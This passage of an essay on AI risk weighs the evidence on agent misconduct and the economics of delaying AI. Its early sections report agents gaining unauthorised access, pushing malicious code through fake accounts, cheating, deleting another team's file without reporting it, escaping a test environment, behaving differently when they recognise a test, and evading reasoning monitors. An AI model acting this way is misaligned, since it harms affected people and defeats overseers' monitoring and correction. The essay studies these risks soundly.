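| GPT | 0% (GPT-5.5), 7% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 32% (GPT-6 Astra) |

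The Claude results are among the best evidence the optimists have. If misconduct is an ordinary fault that developers can find and fix, one would expect drops like the one from 60% to 0.3% between neighbouring versions. But a model can also behave better in a test because it recognises the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement is due to better training and how much to the newer models' awareness that they are being evaluated.

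The GPT models moved in the opposite direction, although their results are also hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the simulation's responses were fabricated, so it might act differently where it believed the consequences were real. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. GPT-5.5's perfect score is not entirely reassuring either, because when it held back, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

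Less dramatic misconduct is much more common. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage that deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

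The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Optimists can point out that all the models in the top seven places came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least two companies can build very capable agents that seldom cheat. People who fear an AI takeover can reply that other companies are selling agents that cheat more than half the time, and that a takeover could happen even if only some developers get it wrong.

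Other studies also suggest that cheating depends more on training than on intelligence. In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability tests, but more capable models were no more prone to it, according to CyberScoop. If that holds, greater intelligence need not bring worse behaviour. Instructions reduce cheating, but not enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though they increased it for four of the models.

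An AI that deletes a colleague's file is still a long way from seizing power. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about what a model would do when more is at stake. This view has some experimental support. In an Anthropic study from August, cited in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. But Gray Swan's rates measure how often agents take forbidden shortcuts, and they are almost no evidence of whether people could stop a system with larger aims.

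### Could people still stop them?

On premise 4, the evidence so far favours the optimists. A human reviewer using ordinary caution stopped Mythos 5's most serious attempt. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and shut down the runs within about an hour. None of the agents tried to break out of the protected environment that separated them from the rest of AISI's computers. Nothing they did involved the kind of discovery Nielsen worries about, one that no society could handle.

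METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reaches a similar conclusion in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Its collection includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR judges that these agents are far from being able to run copies of themselves that could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

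Serious incidents also appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from tests and training. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and no others as serious. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the internet.

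Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but this rate doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it can, because in most of the records the model had no opportunity to reach an outside system. Mythos 5 had that opportunity in AISI's exercise, and it overstepped in nine of 43 runs. The search also relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude, and an earlier search had missed one of the four cases.

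Other evidence also suggests that people's control of AI has limits. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. AISI itself warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped its agents, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable one. It also warns about agents with privileged access inside AI laboratories, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is least reassuring.

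METR's conclusion depends on monitoring, which may also become less reliable. Developers can often check an agent's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Mythos 5's reasoning contained excuses instead, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have accepted similar excuses in another incident. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try.

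A test that finds no failures is limited evidence too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Suppose a model attacks an outsider in one run in a thousand. A test of 300 runs would then find no attacks about 74% of the time, while a million runs in ordinary use would include about a thousand attacks. With today's agents, people could survive those failures and learn from them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But tests on agents that people can still stop cannot show at what level of capability, if any, premise 4 would become true.

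## What does slowing AI cost, and how much risk would justify it?

If nobody knows how dangerous superintelligence would be, one natural response is to slow AI development until researchers know more. Unconditional techno-optimists object that waiting also harms people. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

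Calling a delay in AI "murder" does little to settle whether it is justified. Regulators make companies test new medicines for years, and some patients whom a medicine would have saved die in the meantime. Few people call this murder, because untested medicines kill patients as well. Holding people who slow AI responsible for everyone it would have saved also means holding people who hurry it responsible for everyone it kills. But Andreessen is right that a great many people could die because of a delay. A rough calculation shows how large a reduction in risk would make up for those deaths.

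### The break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year out of a world population of some 8.3 billion, or 0.75%. To compare these deaths with the risk of extinction, we can start from assumptions that favour Andreessen:

1. Unless AI kills everyone, it ends all death as soon as it arrives.
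2. Every person now alive counts equally, and nobody else counts.
3. A one-year delay changes the date and the risk of extinction, and nothing else.

Let *p* be the chance of extinction if AI arrives today, and *q* the chance if it arrives in a year. If it arrives today, the expected share of people who die is *p*. If it arrives in a year, 0.75% die while they wait, and a share *q* of the rest can expect to die afterwards. Waiting therefore saves lives on average if

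*p* − *q* > 0.0075 × (1 − *q*).

If AI would be almost perfectly safe after a year's delay, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. If substantial risk would remain, the threshold is a little lower, because AI can save lives only if it doesn't cause extinction. Königs's pessimist, who sees a 20% chance of extinction, should accept a year's delay if it would bring the risk below about 19.4%.

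A longer delay has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by roughly 7.5 percentage points, so someone who puts the risk at 5% should reject a delay that long under these assumptions, even if researchers were certain to remove all of the risk by then. If only present lives count, it is quite easy to argue for a short delay but hard to argue for a very long one.

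The result also depends on how much good AI would do and on who counts.

| Assumption | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all death | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AI gives each person it saves ten more years, and life-years count instead of lives | 0.19 points |
| AI ends all death, and 100 billion future people count as much as present ones | 0.06 points |

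In the life-years row, AI cures diseases but does not stop ageing. The 62 million people who die in a year of delay then lose a total of 620 million years of life, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.3 billion people. Counting life-years makes delay look less harmful in this case, because most of the people who die in a given year are old and have less to gain from a cure. If AI also stopped ageing, an 85-year-old could gain as many years as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.75 points.

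The 100 billion people in the last row are about as many as would be born in the next 750 years at today's birth rate. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, but delaying AI by a year wouldn't necessarily prevent any of them.

### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

AI might also make people much richer, which the break-even calculation leaves out. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares both benefits with the risk that AI kills everyone. He published the final version in 2024. He uses a standard formula for the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of consuming an amount *c*:

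*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*).

The number *γ* (gamma), which economists call risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*. The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead, which has a utility of zero. If *γ* is greater than 1, utility stays below *ū* no matter how rich people get.

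Jones sets *ū* from the value that Americans appear to put on a year of life, which is around $250,000, or about six times the average person's annual consumption. If we set today's consumption to 1 and *γ* to 2, this gives *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. An average American has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

To find the largest acceptable risk, Jones adds up utility over the whole future, first without AI (*U*₀) and then with it (*U*₁). If AI has a one-time chance *δ* of killing everyone, society should use it when (1 − *δ*) × *U*₁ is greater than *U*₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

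*δ** = 1 − *U*₀ / *U*₁.

With *γ* at 2, the sum over the future for each person now alive comes to

*U* = 7 / (*r* + *m*) − 1 / (*r* + *m* + *g*),

where *m* is the yearly death rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *r* is the rate at which society discounts the future, after an allowance for births. Jones sets *r* at 1%. Without AI, he assumes a death rate of 1% and growth of 2%, so *U*₀ is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10% and does nothing else, *U*₁ is about 341.7 and the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, *U*₁ rises to about 458 and society should accept a risk of up to 29%.

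| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Longer lives change the result so much because the ceiling on utility doesn't limit their value. More consumption makes each year slightly better, up to a limit Americans have nearly reached, but a lower death rate gives people more years. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change a person's chance of being alive. Andreessen's manifesto is mainly about growth and abundance, but in this model the medical argument for taking risks with AI is much stronger than the growth argument, unless *γ* is close to 1.

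When *γ* is 1, the model is also extremely sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version, Jones assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but also creates a yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is 1%, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If it is 2%, society should never start. Jones finds risking so much for wealth unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a *γ* above 1. He also points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they could reasonably accept more risk than rich people.

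If society cares more about the future, these cutoffs fall when AI only makes people richer, but rise when it also halves the death rate. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk drops from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case when Jones lowers the discount rate. In the second, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives too. Jones illustrates this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year. If they live twice as long, there are twice as many people alive at any time, and someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans.

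This result relies on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could have the same medicine thirty years later at much lower risk, most of those future generations would get their long lives anyway, and hurrying would benefit only the people who would otherwise die during the wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, and that his cutoffs apply once it can't. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow pauses, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pauses are optimal.

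Jones also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person's risk of death is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is far worse because nobody would be left to recover. On that view, the cutoffs should be lower.

### How much to spend on safety

Spending money may also reduce the risk, without delaying cures. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

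How much of this to spend depends on what the money would achieve. Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Half of it is unavoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If *S* is the total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^*S*.

The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction would save more than a million American lives in expectation. These figures include only people now alive. If society also gave weight to one future generation as large as the present population, the best share would rise to 29.5%.

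Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and at least 1% was justified in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third, the best amount was nearly always zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on the ranges Jones chose. Still, if safety spending reduces the risk, even an optimist who rejects any delay and cares only about people alive today has good reason to want much more of it.

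### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has written two papers on delaying technology, 23 years apart, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he put the loss from delay far higher than Andreessen does. Energy from the stars is going to waste when an advanced civilisation could use it to support life, and he estimated that each second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses trillions of potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

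Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion and advised utilitarians to make safety their overriding priority. He argued that because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. He said that people who care only about those who already exist should accept only a modified version of this advice.

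In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers the interests of those existing people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill her, but without which she will die anyway. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good. At about 0.07% a year, that means a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

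(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

These numbers are shocking, but they answer a question that nobody faces, since people can also launch later. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances. If *r* is now the rate of that fall, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it, people should launch once the risk has dropped to

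(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

At that point, waiting another year would lose as many expected years of life as it saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for a range of cases, some of which appear here.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
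| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each percentage in the left-hand column is the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year, so at 50% a risk of 20% falls to 10% after one year and 5% after two. Long waits are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. Very fast safety research soon removes most of the risk, so waiting longer adds little, while very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify a long wait.

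However, the model overstates the harm of waiting. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. Applied to the present population, that means more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. People's actual risk of dying is low for decades and then climbs steeply. Suppose the initial risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is after eight months, with the risk still at 18.6%. With the real death rate of 0.75%, the best time is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes some eleven years, or slightly less because the people waiting would be getting older. Much of the paper's case for launching early therefore comes from this simplification.

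Bostrom also finds that people should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life then appeal to them less. They should usually launch sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so he argues that a society that prioritizes the worst off should move faster.

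In Bostrom's most realistic model, when people wait matters as much as how long they wait. Once researchers have a system that is capable of superintelligence but not yet in general use, they can study it directly and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects several weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety at that point, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if the developer is still able to stop at that point. Bostrom acknowledges that leads in AI are short and that a close rival would leave little time for a pause.

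He also warns that real pauses may go wrong. People might pause too early and then refuse to pause again when it would help, or development might move to secret military projects. For reasons like these, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

The break-even rule from the start of this section reconciles the two papers. A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of value it loses. In 2003 Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, so a year's delay lost about a billionth of the total value. In 2026 he counts only people now alive, and in his model 2.5% of them die each year. He has not withdrawn the earlier argument. He says he left out future generations' interests to keep the paper from getting even longer, and that a full judgement would have to include them.

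The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics say that no society should risk its whole future for the sake of one generation. A defender can answer that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and often care little about foreigners alive today. That is true, but most people care about more than their own survival. Many parents would refuse a treatment that gave them a good chance of living for centuries if it also had a 20% chance of killing their children and preventing any grandchildren. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who need the treatment soonest. This offsets some of the concern for children already born, but not the concern for generations who would never exist.

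### Can faster growth make people safer?

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speed can also reduce the risk, and delay can increase it, because the world is already dangerous. Nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses already exist. If each year at the present level of technology carries some chance of catastrophe, a civilisation that stays at that level will eventually suffer one.

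If humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and the stage would last a century at the present pace of technological progress, the chance of surviving it is about 61%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the chance would rise to about 78%. If the danger never ended, catastrophe would come eventually at any speed. People who want humanity to last must therefore hope that the danger is a temporary "time of perils", and if it is, they have a reason to speed up technology.

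Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the danger might pass. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Existential risk could then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in many rich countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would bring the decline in risk sooner.

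This argument concerns what the paper calls state risk, which comes from living with technologies that already exist. Transition risk comes from inventing new ones, which Bostrom compares to drawing balls from an urn. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster would bring a disaster sooner but wouldn't make it more likely. If hurried inventions are more dangerous, speed increases the total risk. For example, if doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, the danger lasts half as long but the total risk doubles.

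Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model supports accelerating AI less than it supports growth in general, because the fear of superintelligence is mostly about transition risk. The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond sensibly. In the model, growth makes people safer largely because richer societies regulate more strictly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their paper is no argument against regulating risky technologies, and they mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of the view they do not support.

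In one of their examples, a ten-year leap forward raises humanity's chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. If faster AI progress added one percentage point to the risk of extinction, that would more than cancel the gain.

Critics doubt that wealth will bring safety. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model made risk depend on consumption, while the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it meets the objection. Rivalry between countries is a harder objection to answer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)*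 (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk, and that the model describes an economy in which humans are still in charge. That condition would fail if a superintelligence were beyond human control, and nobody would be left to buy more safety.

In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), takes this to show that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk. But 2PM also quotes a passage from the paper in which faster growth can increase transition risk. If the safest growth rate is above zero, a permanent halt is a mistake, but AI development could still be too fast at present.

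The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the long-run benefit of bringing progress forward depends on whether this also brings forward the end of humanity. Say humanity has ten centuries left, the first worth 1, the second worth 2, and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. A burst of progress then lets people skip the first century and start with the one worth 2. If humanity's end has a fixed date, set perhaps by an asteroid, there is time for an extra century worth 11, and the total rises to 65. But if humanity's own technology will destroy it, the end also comes a century earlier. People then live through only the centuries worth 2 to 10, and the total falls to 54.

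Ord thinks nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, so the long-run case for speeding up progress as a whole is uncertain. He suggests trying to change the kind of progress people make rather than only how soon it happens. His argument does not cover the benefits to people now alive, who may well gain from faster progress even if humanity's whole future is no better for it. As in Bostrom's two papers, the value of speed depends heavily on whose interests are counted.

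### What the camps disagree about

Supporters and opponents of rapid AI development could agree on all of this arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about the probability of catastrophe, how much a delay would lower it, whose lives count and how soon the benefits would come.

Estimates of the existential risk from AI vary widely. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Belrose and Pope estimate about 1%. If they are right, and only the lives of people alive today count, a delay of more than about sixteen months would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk. If the risk were 10%, the limit would be about thirteen years.

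But even a high risk justifies waiting only if the delay reduces it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) writes that nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan models an AI company during the 18 months in which its systems go from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at almost everything. In the model, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75% at full speed. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same path up to a year late, the chance falls to 8%. That reduction is far larger than the break-even threshold, and customers lose only 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

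These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, not measurements. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, a year will not be enough. Gan also shows that going slowly does not make people safer by itself, because it spreads the same dangerous steps over more months and exposes people for longer to systems that are already risky. A delay helps only if researchers use it well. Andreessen thinks the danger is imaginary, so he sees almost no risk for a delay to reduce. Someone who thinks the danger is real could also oppose an early delay if they believe researchers can learn little until stronger systems exist. Bostrom's later models often lead to the same conclusion.

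The threshold depends most on whose lives count. Counting everyone who might live in the next billion years, rather than only people now alive, lowers it by a factor of several million. This is a moral choice, so further evidence about AI cannot settle it. But people who count only the present generation can still favour delay if they think a year of research would lower the risk by more than one percentage point.

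Bostrom expects systems just short of superintelligence to lower death rates only slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world. Even with this lag, delaying AI by a year may delay the cures by a full year. But if treatments are held up by a shortage of hospitals, trials and money, the cures may be delayed by much less.

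## How do AI developers who take the risk seriously defend going ahead?

Several people leading AI development say that it could cause a catastrophe, and they are building it anyway. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, have published essays that promise enormous benefits if people handle the technology well. They are conditional techno-optimists, but their conditions differ, and they disagree even more about what should happen if a condition isn't met.

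### What they promise and what it depends on

Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) partly because people kept taking him for a pessimist. He imagines AI that outdoes Nobel prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would still have to wait for cells to grow and for clinical trials to finish. But he thinks a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that cleverer scientists could make them much sooner. For example, biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast and so fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten.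 He expects this to bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and perhaps a lifespan of 150 years.

He is less confident about the rest. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. From his starting figure of $2,000, it would take about ten. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy unless people work to make that happen.

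In his second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warns that AI might turn on people, help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or let a government or company seize power permanently. It might also put a large part of the population out of work. He rejects the claim that training inevitably produces systems that seek power, because he thinks the theory is too simple for such messy systems. But he finds it plausible that some capable model will become persistently destructive for a reason nobody foresaw, such as having learned from too many stories about rebellious machines.

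He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully". He says this requires better training, tools for looking inside a model, public disclosure of problems, and laws that cover every developer. If strong evidence of danger emerges, he wants "proportionately strong" rules, though he does not say what evidence would be enough. He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

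Altman takes a lighter tone in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He suggests that researchers first solve alignment, so that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI works toward what they collectively want in the long run. Companies would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The order is sensible, but Altman doesn't say what to do if the first step fails, and competition gives companies a reason to start the second step early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that the essay tries to convince people that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be.

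Suleyman sets the most demanding condition. He told The National (2025) that developers should have to prove that they can contain what they build, and that AI that can improve itself, set its own goals and act completely autonomously looks uncontrollable to him. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how to keep a system safe when it is designed to keep getting smarter than people. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that "has the potential to run away from us".

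In the meantime he wants to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems with limited autonomy that mostly work in one field, such as medicine or energy. He accepts that this may mean giving up some capability. His main example is a Microsoft program that diagnosed 85% of a set of very hard published medical cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. But that program coordinates general-purpose language models, and it got its best result with OpenAI's o3. Such narrow products may be safer to use, but they still depend on somebody building the broad systems that worry him.

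| Developer | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Companies and governments act carefully and in time | Stronger rules in proportion to the evidence, but no general halt |
| Altman | Researchers solve alignment before superintelligence spreads | No stated plan |
| Suleyman | Developers can prove that people can contain and control the system | Stop developing it |

### Should careful people build it first?

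It would seem natural to wait until these conditions are met. AI developers have a long-standing argument against waiting. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They founded OpenAI together that year. Amodei now makes much the same case, which runs roughly as follows:

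1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever any one company decides.
2. The result will be better if the people who build it are careful.
3. A company at the frontier can study the most capable systems and can influence how rivals and lawmakers treat them.
4. Therefore careful people should build powerful AI and stay at the frontier.

This argument does not rely on benefits such as cures for cancer, and on Amodei's own view it cannot. He wrote in 2024 that market forces will bring AI and many of its benefits anyway, whereas the size of the risks depends on what people do. If he is right, other companies would deliver many of the same benefits without Anthropic, so the case for Anthropic's existence depends on it making the outcome safer.

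For the first step, Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refuses to follow it, others will follow it "nearly as fast". This is plausible for a single company, and it does not depend on the stronger claim by Mechanize's founders that the whole course of technology is fixed. But it does not apply to the companies as a group. Each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, even though together they are the reason AI is advancing so quickly.

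The second step depends on how competition changes each company's behaviour. Suppose a careless company has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 5% chance. If only the first to reach superintelligence matters, and the careful company has an even chance of being first, its entry into the race lowers the risk from 15% to 10%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry, the careful company's risk might rise to 10% and the careless one's to 25%. The overall risk would then be 17.5%, higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

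The case is harder to make if being first does not settle the matter. Amodei himself writes that the worst companies "can still be a danger to everyone" even if the best ones behave excellently. If both companies build superintelligence and either system could independently cause the catastrophe, the risk is

1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 19.25%.

The careful company has increased the overall risk, because its system is one more that could go wrong. To make up for this, it would have to cut its rival's risk from 15% to below about 10.5%. It might do so by using its own AI for defence, though Amodei doubts that good AI can always stop bad AI, since some technologies favour the attacker. Otherwise it would need the influence claimed in the third step.

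Anthropic has had some influence. Amodei says that other companies have adopted parts of its method of training a model on a written set of principles. Some also use classifiers, separate programs that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. California and New York passed AI safety laws that Anthropic supported, although those laws are mainly about disclosure. But Amodei reports failure on larger matters, saying that American policymakers have largely rejected his proposals on chip exports and regulation because there is so much money to be made. He also worries that companies will drop their classifiers to save money, since classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models.

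The most serious objection to the argument is that acting on it intensifies the race it takes as given. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010, with safety among its founders' concerns. Altman and Musk started OpenAI after Google had bought DeepMind, and Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. Each new company could argue that it would handle AI more carefully, but each also became another strong competitor. Microsoft may be repeating the pattern. Suleyman rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took his new team there as a sign that the company intended to catch up in a crowded race.

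Events in 2022 partly support both sides. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude but decided not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google and others rushed to respond. Anthropic's restraint did not delay its competitors for long, as the first step predicts. But OpenAI, which set off the rush, had been founded to make AI development safer. Alignment research also contributed, because ChatGPT relied on a method of training models from human feedback that Amodei had helped develop as safety work.

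Defenders can reply that Google would have built such systems eventually, and that without OpenAI and Anthropic fewer people with access to them would have worried about safety, though nobody can test this. Quartz reads Amodei's 2026 essay as saying that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that reading is right, the essay supports binding outside rules, which Amodei does want, more than it supports relying on any company's good intentions.

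### Does competition with China change the answer?

Amodei argues that if all the companies stopped together, authoritarian countries would carry on. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey them. AI could replace both, monitor everyone's conversations and tailor propaganda to each listener. A dictatorship with those tools might never fall, and if it ruled the whole world, that would be an existential catastrophe even though people survived.

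In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies would secure their chip supplies, develop AI quickly and deny key equipment to their adversaries. The democracies would then share the benefits with countries that joined them. In 2026 he put more emphasis on gaining time. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and argues that refusing to sell it chips and chipmaking machines would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

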